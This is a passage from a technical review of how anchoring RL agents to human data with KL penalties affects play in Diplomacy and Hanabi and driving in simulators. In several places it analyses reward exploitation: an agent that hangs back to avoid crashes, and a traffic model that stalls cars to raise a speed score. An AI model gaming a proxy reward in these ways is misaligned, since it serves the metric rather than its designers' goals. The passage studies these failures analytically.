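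The results differed in the full seven-player game. The researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all players' squared counts, so equally good players average one seventh, or 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, plans its moves using models trained on human games. The researchers also trained a "human-started" agent, which began with networks trained on human games and, during training, chose only among moves that a fixed model of human play proposed.

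| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

Each DORA run had most likely settled on its own conventions, since a difference in skill cannot explain these results. DORA scored below average among SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. The two DORA runs used the same method with different random seeds, and each did badly among copies of the other.

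The human-started agent scored only 3.2% among DORAs, probably because it didn't share their conventions rather than because it played like a human. DORA from another training run scored the same 3.2%.

The agent started from human play but became less compatible with it during training. Its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that could also update the model proposing its moves scored 18.6% after 300,000 updates. Neither version was penalised for departing from human behaviour.

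### Search with a penalty for unlikely moves

Jacob and colleagues added such a penalty to the search an agent runs before each move. In piKL, their method for Diplomacy, the human clone lists each player's likely sets of orders, and another network then estimates how well each player would do after any combination of them.

The algorithm then simulates the coming turn 512 times. In each round, every player draws a set of orders at random from its current policy. The algorithm calculates what each of a player's alternatives would have earned against the orders that the others drew, and updates that alternative's average value, Q(a). It then sets the player's policy for the next round:

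π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}

Here τ is the human clone and κ is a temperature that shrinks over the rounds. When λ is zero, this is Hedge, a standard regret minimisation method that shifts probability towards the orders a player would most regret not having chosen. When λ is positive, the policy approaches the usual optimum for a reverse KL penalty as κ shrinks. The agent draws its actual orders from the average of its policies over all rounds.

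The penalty applies to all seven simulated players, so the agent also expects the others to play roughly as people do. In Diplomacy, this may matter as much as the restraint on its own moves, because a support order is useless if the other player makes a different move than the agent predicted.

Jacob and colleagues prove that after many rounds, the final policy's KL divergence from the clone is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 10 nats when λ is 0.1 and 1,000 nats when λ is 0.001. These limits are too loose to guarantee human-like play, so experiments are needed to test whether piKL plays like people.

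### Predicting human moves and winning games

In Jacob and colleagues' tree search for chess and Go, a setting called c acts as the penalty weight, with larger values keeping the search closer to the clone. The chess clone learned from about 10 million online games between players rated 1900 to 1999, and the Go clone from about 73,000 professional games. The researchers measured how often the program's top-ranked move matched the human's, and how often the search beat the clone alone.

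| Setting | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: wins against clone | Go: human moves matched | Go: wins against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Loosening the anchor from c = 10 to c = 2 made the program stronger and more human-like. Below c = 2, it kept getting stronger but became less human-like, and at c = 0.5 it matched fewer human moves than the clone did.

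Search probably improves the predictions because strong players look ahead and the clone does not. The gains were larger for stronger players and in slower games, which fits this explanation. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, the best setting added 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in the slowest games, where players had 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. For players rated around 1100, search added at most 0.2 points. Search without a human anchor is much less human-like. KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained without human games, matched about 43% of the professionals' moves.

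No people played against these chess and Go programs, so the results don't show how people would find them as opponents or teachers. They do show that light anchoring can make a program resemble recorded players more closely while making it much stronger than a clone.

In Diplomacy, one piKL agent played against six copies of the clone. With a heavy penalty (λ = 0.1), it predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 21.1%. With a light penalty (λ = 0.001), it scored 52.7% and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately than the same search with no penalty, which scored 46.5%.

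This test favours an agent that expects its opponents to act like clones, because they all are. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the advantage nearly disappeared. piKL with λ at 0.001 scored 32.9%, and a similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%.

### Diplodocus and a range of penalty weights

If all simulated players have the same λ, they all weigh winning against habit in the same way. To build Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues instead drew a new λ for each player from a fixed list in every round of the search.

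Suppose the clone gives one set of orders nine times the probability of another, but the less common set would raise the player's expected score by 5 percentage points. A player with a λ of 0.1 would choose the less common set about 15% of the time, and one with a λ of 0.01 would choose it about 94% of the time. A search that includes both kinds of player accounts for cautious, conventional opponents as well as calculating ones.

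During play, Diplodocus treated each player's λ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but it chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001. At that weight, an expected gain of about 0.02 percentage points outweighs even a nine-to-one human preference. The anchor therefore did little to restrain the agent's final choice directly, and mainly affected how the agent predicted other players' actions and valued positions. The researchers used larger weights on the opening turn to make the agent's openings more varied and human-like.

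Self-play training used the same kind of search throughout, with the clone frozen, so the value network learned how positions turn out when everyone plays well but roughly as people do. The researchers trained Diplodocus-High with weights drawn from 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with weights drawn from 0.0001 and 0.1.

### The Diplomacy tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each with six people. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was a machine but not which one. The organisers paid participants by the hour, not by results, to discourage collusion.

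| Agent | How it used human data | Average score | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training and play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout training and play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained with clones as the other players, without a penalty on itself | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks are out of the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. The highest-ranked human came second, averaging 25% over 13 games.

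DORA scored 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, a gap of nearly three standard errors, which supports the argument about conventions in games with real people. DORA could beat the best players one on one but was only average in the seven-player game. The evidence for the penalty is weaker. BRBot had no penalty on its own moves but trained with models that imitated human players, and it finished only 3 to 4 points behind Diplodocus, less than one standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players.

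The differences between the agents were clearer in games among bots. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, while BRBot scored 18%. An agent that started from the human clone but had no penalty scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%. The standard errors were about one percentage point. But five of the eight reference bots used the same search method as Diplodocus, which may have given it an advantage.

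Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played. Their comments are the most direct evidence of odd behaviour by the agents. They said DORA picked fights on too many fronts, misjudged what people would do and failed to support potential allies. BRBot constantly issued support orders, many nonsensical, and sometimes appeared to invite other players to take its own supply centres. All three named one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

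The experts disagreed about which version deserved this praise. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another found it very weak and complained of meaningless support orders, so the anchor did not remove such orders entirely. The third said that Diplodocus-Low made some moves that were stronger than a person's and that one would not expect from a person. The penalty apparently discouraged much of the strange signalling without ruling out good new ideas.

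### Cicero

Conventions matter even more when players can talk. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which played the full version of the game, where players negotiate through written messages. Cicero planned its moves with piKL, using an anchor that predicted people's orders from both the board and the conversation. A language model then wrote messages to suit the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. This result is for the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the anchor contributed.

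### Hanabi with human partners

Unlike Diplomacy, which mixes cooperation with rivalry, Hanabi is purely cooperative. In the two-player version, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. The players try to build five coloured suits in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and lose all their points if they make three wrong plays. Hints are limited, so players give them conventional meanings. For example, a hint that picks out a single card might mean that the partner should play it.

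Jacob and colleagues had already tested anchored search in Hanabi without human partners. A clone predicted 63.6% of human moves, while search without a penalty predicted 25.3%. With the penalty weight λ set to 2, search predicted 62.4% and averaged 21.6 points when both players used it, compared with 20.2 for search without a penalty and 8.8 for the clone. Useful values of λ are larger than in Diplomacy because the maximum score is 25 in Hanabi and 1 in Diplomacy.

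Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent to play with people. They trained a model to imitate human play from about 235,000 online games, then used anchored search with a range of weights to generate another 250,000 games by simulated players of different strengths. A second model, trained on the simulated games, served as the agent's partner during reinforcement learning.

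During this training, the agent chose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)

where Q(a) is the expected future score, τ is the original human clone and λ is 0.1. A move that people make a tenth as often therefore has to be worth about 0.23 points more. This is a mild penalty, meant mainly to settle close decisions in favour of human habits. When playing with people, the agent also searched ahead to avoid severe mistakes in unfamiliar situations. This search kept it close to its own trained policy instead of to the clone.

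An agent that trains with a fixed model of a person can learn odd moves that make the model respond well but would confuse a real person. The penalty guards against this. Hu and colleagues suspected that their comparison agent, which trained with the plain clone and no penalty, had learned such moves. It averaged 23.2 points with the clone, a very high score with such a weak partner.

In the main trial, 56 volunteers each played with a human expert, the comparison agent and the anchored agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. They could not chat or agree on conventions beforehand.

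| Partner | Average score, all 56 volunteers | Average score, the 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 23.1 |
| Agent without a penalty | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Anchored agent | 17.2 | 19.3 |

Across all the volunteers, both agents outscored the human experts. The two agents' scores differed by half a point, far less than the standard errors of about 1.3 points. If the penalty prevented confusing moves, the effect was too small for this trial to detect.

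The agents did worse with expert volunteers, which suggests that an anchor can make an agent compatible only with the kind of people in its data. Experts did much better with each other, probably because they shared a few well-known sets of conventions. The training games came from a site that such experts seldom use, so the clone had learned the habits of a different group.

Hu and colleagues also had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games each, knowing which one they were playing with. The experts averaged 22.2 points with the anchored agent and had perfect scores in 32% of 113 games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% of 111 games with the comparison agent. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 for the average and 0.058 for perfect games). The comparison agent also lacked the improved partner model and the search during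 play, and the researchers lacked the resources to test the components separately, so even a real advantage might not have come from the penalty.

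## Driving simulations: adding rewards to large-scale imitation

Like Hanabi players, drivers rely on shared conventions, but an agent that breaks them on a real road can kill someone, so the experiments below all used simulators. Recordings of human driving are plentiful. Lu and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, to train BC-SAC, an agent that combines behaviour cloning with soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning method that trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and the actor shifts towards actions with higher estimates. BC-SAC also trains the actor with a cloning loss on the recordings, making one imitation update for every eight updates from reward.

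The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. It starts to fall when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The agent earns nothing for making progress. Lu and colleagues kept the reward this simple because good driving is hard to define, and they relied on imitation for everything except safety.

They compared BC-SAC with three other agents: a clone, an agent trained on the reward alone, and MGAIL, which uses a discriminator to imitate people in the simulator. A separate classifier ranked scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of scenes:

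| Agent | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a scene with at least one collision or departure from the road. Route progress is the distance the agent covered as a share of the human driver's.

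In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than the agent trained on reward alone. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better, but the 0.36-point gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. The reward seems to help most in dangerous situations, as Lu and colleagues intended.

### An agent that hangs back

Because the reward omits progress, the experiment also tests whether agents exploit the reward. A car that barely moves will seldom hit anything or leave the road, but it is useless as transport. The agent trained on reward alone covered only 71% of the distance that human drivers did. It also swerved and accelerated abruptly, often choosing the most extreme steering and acceleration available.

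Adding the cloning loss brought the agent's actions much closer to human actions and cut the shortfall in progress from 29 points to 12. Progress also depended on the training scenes. BC-SAC made 95% of the human progress when it trained on all scenes and 75% when it trained on only the hardest 1%, although progress with the hardest scenes varied widely between runs.

An exploit should raise the proxy reward, but the agent trained on reward alone covered less than three quarters of the distance and still failed more often than BC-SAC, so this is not a clear case of one. The failures may be partly due to log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react. In one scene the agent slowed down in an intersection and the car behind ran into it, where a real driver would probably have braked. Driving slowly is therefore riskier in this simulator than on a real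 road. Log replay also favours the anchored agent because, as Lu and colleagues point out, replayed traffic is realistic only while the agent stays near the recorded path.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a clearer example of this. An early version of its traffic model scored higher on a speed measure because it made most of the steered road users stall.

A designer who notices the omission can correct the reward. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the agent travelled considerably further with little loss of safety, but a large reward made the driving less safe. They also varied the weight on imitation, using a smaller set of training scenes, and found the fewest failures when imitation and reward were balanced.

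They then sorted 80 failures by cause, 40 each from BC-SAC and MGAIL, so the counts show the mix of failures and not how often each agent failed. Seven of BC-SAC's failures were collisions after it entered the wrong lane or merged badly, compared with none of MGAIL's. BC-SAC had one collision after running a red light and MGAIL had two. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, a replayed vehicle hit the agent because the agent was no longer where the recorded car had been.

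The reward doesn't cover lanes or traffic lights, so BC-SAC could learn those rules only from imitation. Its cloning loss applies only in recorded situations, few of which involve a car that has strayed halfway into the wrong lane. MGAIL compares its driving with human driving in the situations it reaches, which may explain why it had no failures of this kind.

### When human drivers see more than the car

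An action that was right for a human can be wrong for an agent that imitates it. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog. The human drivers could see far ahead and drove fast. The car should slow down, but the recordings contain no examples of people driving in fog. The researchers call this difference in perception an "imitation gap".

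They first demonstrated the problem in a small maze. The expert always knew where the goal was and went straight there, while the learner could see only the squares around it. The learner needed to search, but cloning didn't teach it to because the expert never searched. More demonstrations from the same expert would not have helped. When both had the same view, cloning worked very well.

Grislain and colleagues restricted what a driving agent could perceive, for example by hiding everything more than four metres away or adding errors to its estimate of its own position. They trained clones on about 153,000 recorded scenes, then trained other agents with the same cloning loss plus a small penalty for each step spent in a collision or off the road. The cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement learning loss 0.05.

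The added reward made driving slightly safer. With an unrestricted view, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 22.2% to 21.2%. With a four-metre view in all directions, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 7.2% to 4.3%, while collisions hardly changed. The agent controlled only the car that had made the recording, so the other traffic presumably did not react to its driving.

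In most settings the reward also brought the agent closer to the recorded human path, so a small reward does not necessarily conflict with imitation. With the most restricted view, however, a four-metre cone, the agent drove more safely but less like the human. Agents trained with the reward sometimes braked hard when something came into view, whereas a person would have seen it earlier and slowed smoothly. Hard braking is sensible for a car with such a limited view, but a strong anchor to human driving would discourage it.

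The imitation gap may not explain all of the improvement. The reward reduced collisions about as much for an agent with an unrestricted view as for most of the agents with restricted ones. Grislain and colleagues reply that even an unrestricted agent lacks some information that human drivers have, such as the sound of a horn. But the reward would also help in every setting if it were correcting ordinary compounding error.

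### Fine-tuning pretrained driving models

More recent projects usually train a large model on recorded driving first, then improve it with a shorter period of reinforcement learning. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, did this with a model that controls every road user in a scene, so the traffic reacts. They did not use a KL penalty. Their reward for each road user is

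r = −(distance from its recorded position) − λ · (1 if it is in a collision, otherwise 0)

λ is the weight on collisions, and the distance term is the anchor. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's overall realism score from 0.490 to 0.597. A model trained from scratch on the same reward reached only 0.320, so the pretraining was essential.

Most of the improvement in safety came from the distance term. The realism score for collisions rose from 0.544 to 0.834 with no collision penalty (λ = 0), and to 0.863 with λ at 2. With λ at 10 it was 0.831, and the average distance from the recorded paths was about a quarter larger than with no penalty. The model apparently learned to recover from its own small errors by practising in the simulator while the distance term pulled it back to the human path. However, the realism score for how quickly vehicles turn fell from 0.504 to 0.451.

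Five later projects varied the strength of the anchor or removed it:

- Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGNIFIED*, fine-tuned a vision-language model that writes the car's planned path as a list of coordinates. Like BC-SAC's, their reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. They add a reverse KL penalty.
- Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, pretrained a driver on 2,000 hours of human driving, then alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation in photorealistic reconstructions of busy streets.
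- Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, trained a language model to choose manoeuvres, with a reward of +1 for arriving and −1 for a serious error. They add a forward KL penalty. Their demonstrations came from the CARLA simulator, not from real roads.
- *ReCogDrive* (2025) uses a benchmark's driving score as the reward, which covers safety, comfort and progress, and adds a cloning loss towards the pretrained model.
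- Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained simulated traffic directly on a realism score, with a KL penalty.

| Project | Measure | Imitation only | No anchor, or the weakest tried | Best anchor | Strongest tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Plans with a collision (lower is better) | 10.10% | 9.76% (none) | 8.76% | 9.76% |
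| Gao and colleagues | Collision ratio (lower is better) | 0.229 | 0.143 (none) | 0.089 | 0.137 |
| Fu and colleagues | Routes completed | 49.30% | 46.73% (none) | 55.09% | |
| *ReCogDrive* | Driving score | 86.8 | 85.9 (weakest) | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| Pei and colleagues | Realism score | 0.7734 | 0.7732 (weakest) | 0.7740 | 0.7724 |

An anchored model did best in every project, and where researchers tried several anchor strengths, a moderate one worked best. The differences in Pei and colleagues' results are tiny, and they got a slightly larger gain, to 0.7746, from another round of supervised training after reinforcement learning. Picking the best of several settings also makes the anchor look a little more effective than it is.

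These results provide little evidence about whether anchoring suppresses exploits. Suppressing an exploit should lower the training reward, but the anchored models did better on measures that were part of that reward or close to it. The anchor seems to have kept training stable and preserved driving skills, much as it preserved the Minecraft agent's skills. But when Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning beyond two passes, the share of routes completed fell to 45.12%, below its level before reinforcement learning began. They attribute the drop to forgetting.

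Chen and colleagues come closest to a test of exploitation, because their reward also omits progress. Their anchored model's route progress rose from 95% to about 100%, so it did not exploit the omission by making less progress. But the anchor may not be the reason, because when they removed the penalty for comparison, they measured collisions and distance from the recorded path, not progress. The average distance did increase without the penalty, from 1.71 metres to 1.87.

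Gao and colleagues found that the anchor had a mixed effect on unrealistic driving. Their best mixture kept the car about 25% closer to the human path than reinforcement learning alone did, but its acceleration and braking were slightly jerkier. Of the mixtures they tried, imitation alone had the smoothest acceleration and braking but also the most collisions.

Gao and colleagues and *ReCogDrive* used simulators in which the other traffic did not react. Chen and colleagues compared each plan with recorded traffic without letting the car drive and replan. Road users did react to one another in the experiments of Pei and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, so the benefit of an anchor is not just a product of replaying recorded traffic.

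A KL penalty does not always help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a robot navigation policy, reports better performance without one, probably because the robot could then adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its pretraining data. The fine-tuning already limited the size of each update and froze much of the network. *CLEAR* (2026) instead limits the driving policy by design, training it only to adjust a pretrained model's plan.

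*AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines several restraints on a driving policy. The policy chooses from 8,192 paths derived from recorded driving. During reinforcement learning, Lim and colleagues froze the pretrained network, trained only a small set of added parameters, and penalised KL divergence from the imitation policy. They warn that the car may still drive through red lights, because the labels used to train its planner do not include the state of the lights.

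## Driving simulations: self-play with a small amount of human data

BC-SAC and the fine-tuned driving models learned mostly from recordings and used reward to correct their mistakes. Self-play projects rely mostly on reward instead. Their agents start from random behaviour and learn by driving among copies of themselves. Human data influences them only through a KL penalty for deviating from a model of human driving.

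As in Diplomacy, agents trained only with copies of themselves can settle on conventions that people don't share. To check for this, researchers test a trained agent in the same scene with copies of itself and then with cars that replay logged human driving. If it collides much more often with the replayed cars, it was probably relying on its copies to drive as it does.

The anchored agents below all trained in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains about 500,000 nine-second traffic recordings. Each simulated car starts where a real car started and usually has to reach where that car ended up.

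### Thirty minutes of driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky call their 2024 method HR-PPO, for human-regularised PPO. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and zero otherwise. The simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road, so a crash cost the agent its chance of a reward. The penalty was forward KL to a clone of 30 minutes of driving, and training used only 200 scenes. These are the results in 10,000 scenes that the agents had not seen:

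| Agent | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed drivers | Left the road, replay | Reached goal, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Self-play, anchored | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |

Replacing the copies with recorded drivers tripled the unanchored agent's collision rate, raising it by 18 percentage points. The anchored agent's rate rose by 8 points. The anchored agent also left the road about 2 points more often, which lowers its collision rate slightly because a car that has left the road can no longer hit anyone. That difference is small compared with the gap in collision rates, which was almost 13 points in the anchored agent's favor.

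The extra departures from the road are a drawback, and they became more common as the penalty weight increased. Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute them to poor actions that the agent picked up from the clone, which means the anchor passed on some of the flaws in its data along with the human habits.

When the agent controlled every car in the training scenes, anchoring lowered the goal rate by about one percentage point. The cars' average displacement from their recorded positions fell from 1.32 to 0.54, compared with 0.31 for the clone. But in new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded driving, anchoring raised the goal rate by 9 points.

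Averages over all scenes understate the anchor's effect, because more than 70% of the recorded paths never cross anyone else's. Where paths did cross in the training scenes, the unanchored agent collided 40 to 65% of the time. The anchored agent's collision rate was only about 5 to 8 points higher than when it drove among copies of itself. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the anchored agent kept more distance and could better anticipate the recorded drivers.

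An agent can also learn about human traffic by training directly against the replayed cars. This lowered the rate of collisions with replayed drivers in new scenes to 19.5% without an anchor and 11.4% with one. The anchored version collided less often than the anchored self-play agent, but it reached slightly fewer goals and did considerably worse when it controlled every car in the scene.

### The Waymo realism score

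A simulated driver can avoid replayed cars without driving like a person, so many projects also report the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated traffic. The score measures how likely the real events would have been if traffic behaved as it does in the simulation.

An evaluator runs each scene 32 times for eight seconds. For a feature such as a car's speed, the 32 runs give a distribution of simulated speeds at each moment, and the evaluator looks up the probability p_t that this distribution gives to the recorded speed. The score for that car and feature is

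m = exp[(1/N) · Σ ln p_t]

where N is the number of moments with valid data. This is a geometric mean, so a few bad misses count heavily. If the simulation gives the recorded speed a probability of 0.5 half the time and 0.02 the other half, the ordinary average is 0.26 but m is only 0.1. The evaluator averages m over the cars and then combines nine features, which cover movement, interaction with other road users and position on the map, into a single number. Higher is better.

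The score rewards matching the recording even when the recording is wrong. *SPACeR* shows scenes where sensor noise made two recorded vehicles overlap, which counts as a collision. Simulated cars that pass each other safely then get a low collision score, while cars that reproduce the overlap get a high one. The same happens when a recorded car touches the edge of the road. In another scene, the real driver turned into a car park and the simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car got a low map score even though it never crossed the kerb.

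These faults affect comparisons between anchored and unanchored agents, because a penalty for departing from human recordings could raise an agent's score partly by making it reproduce the errors in those recordings. Small differences in the score are therefore weak evidence. The score is also a poor measure of safety, as the results for the imitation models in the next two experiments show.

### A large motion model as the anchor

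*SPACeR* uses a motion model with 3.2 million parameters as its anchor, instead of a small clone. The model was trained on the full Waymo dataset, then trained further in simulation to stay near the recorded trajectories. The agents trained for a billion steps in 10,000 scenes, with rewards for reaching their destinations and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths.

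| Driver | Realism | Distance from recorded path, closest run | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 0.710 | 12.7 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Self-play, anchored to a clone | 0.716 | 12.3 | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Self-play, anchored to the motion model | 0.741 | 4.1 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Motion model alone | 0.766 | 1.5 | 6% | 9% |

The large anchor brought the cars much closer to the recorded paths but made no clear difference to safety, since the collision rates of the three self-play agents differ by less than the variation between runs. The motion model was the most realistic driver in the table, but it also crashed and left the road most often.

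The second row is a rerun of HR-PPO that did much worse than the 2024 results suggested. One possible reason is its low penalty weight of 0.01, which the researchers chose because higher weights made training unstable. With the motion model as the anchor, they could raise the weight to 1 with similar results. The rerun also used a different set of actions, and its clone, unlike the motion model, observed only what was near the car.

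The final text of *SPACeR* defines its KL penalty as reverse KL, KL(π‖τ), rather than the forward KL of HR-PPO. An ablation separates this penalty from the reward of ln τ(a|s):

| Training signal | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Goal reward and ln τ reward | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| KL penalty and safety penalties, no goal reward | 0.74 | 4.7 |
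| The same, with ln τ reward | 0.74 | 4.7 |

Almost all of the effect came from the KL penalty. With the ln τ reward alone, the agents' choices became steadily more predictable during training, while the KL penalty preserved their variety. The penalty also probably gives a less noisy signal, because it compares all the action probabilities at each step instead of scoring only the action taken.

The fourth row of the ablation shows that, with the anchor in place, the researchers could remove the goal reward without losing realism. That reward can encourage exploits because it gives cars a reason to rush. The cars kept moving without it because the anchor kept their behavior close to that of human drivers, who keep moving. An anchor can therefore make a troublesome reward term unnecessary, and removing the term is more reliable than trying to outweigh it.

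The anchor did not have to be very good. Agents trained with an anchor model that had only 0.3 million parameters and a realism score of 0.636 still reached 0.732.

The researchers wanted to use these agents as traffic for testing other driving systems, so they scored 38 such systems in traffic made up of their agents, the motion model's cars, or log replay. The scores with their agents agreed less with the log-replay scores than those with the motion model's cars did. The researchers take this as a sign that their agents react more realistically, for example by slowing down when a test car cuts in. That may be right, but unrealistic traffic would also lower the agreement.

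### Spiced self-play

In 2026 Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the HR-PPO experiment on a much larger scale. They call the method spiced self-play because it adds a small amount of human data to self-play. A faster simulator let the agents train for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The 2024 agents had taken five days to complete 140 million steps. The new agents also trained in up to 50,000 scenes instead of 200.

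The researchers cloned four anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They used only the movements of the Waymo car that made each recording, with an expert human at the wheel, because the positions of the surrounding cars were less accurate. The penalty was forward KL in the states that the agent visits, with a fixed weight of 0.075. Nothing in the reward described good manners. These are the results with replayed drivers in 10,000 new scenes:

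| Human data in the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

A collision counts as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data didn't reduce them further. An imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. When it controlled every car in the scene, 6.1% of the cars collided.

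With a 30-minute anchor, the agent had fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often as without one, so the share of trips without incident hardly changed. With only 10 minutes of data, the anchored agent was worse overall than the unanchored one. The clone trained on those 10 minutes completed only 24% of the replay scenes by itself.

Collisions that were not the agent's fault also became more common. Subtracting the at-fault rate from the total collision rate gives 0.6% without an anchor, 2.5% with 10 minutes of data and 1.3% with 30 minutes. This increase may be an artefact of the test, because the anchored agents drive more slowly and replayed cars don't brake for a slow car ahead. But it means the anchor looks better when judged by at-fault collisions than by all collisions. For the 30-minute anchor, the fall in all collisions from 2.7% to 2.0% is within the margins of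 error.

### Less rushing and milder crashes

The strongest evidence for the anchor is that it made the agents drive more like people. Unanchored agents took 38 steps on average to finish, or 3.8 seconds, while anchored agents took 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds. That is closer to human pace, though probably still too fast, since the recordings last nine seconds. The average error along the direction of travel, which comes mostly from agents getting ahead of the human driver, fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6. The sideways error fell from 2.4 metres to 1.3 because the agents swerved less.

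The anchored agents earned less reward by driving this way. The training discounted reward by 1% per step, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99^38, or about 0.68, and arriving after 64 steps is worth about 0.53. Going by these averages, the penalty reduced the agents' reward for arriving by nearly a quarter. This is expected if the anchor suppresses a habit that the reward encourages. In the fine-tuned driving models, by contrast, anchoring mostly raised the training score.

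The anchor also made a smaller share of collisions serious, even though the agents lost one point for any collision, regardless of severity. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the severity of each at-fault collision from the sudden change in the car's velocity. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when this change exceeds 15 miles per hour, which happened in 23.3% of these collisions without an anchor and 2.0% with one. The worst impact fell from 14.8 metres per second to 7.4, while mild collisions were about as mild as before.

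The counts behind these percentages are small, and the 2.0% seems to be a single crash. The researchers list 213 at-fault collisions without an anchor and 62 with one, but they probably measured severity for only some of the collisions, because no whole number out of 62 gives 2.0%, while one out of 51 does. The difference is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. The imitation model again had the highest realism, at 0.755. *SPACeR* used a different simulator, so the scores themselves are not comparable, but the gain here is at least as large, even though the anchor was cloned from half an hour of driving and *SPACeR*'s was trained on the whole dataset. A large anchor therefore doesn't seem necessary, provided that the penalty is strong enough to have an effect and training remains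 stable.

### Harder scenes and cars that react

The researchers also picked the 200 scenes where the Waymo car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran each scene ten times. They tested the agents with replayed drivers, then with cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which brakes for a car ahead.

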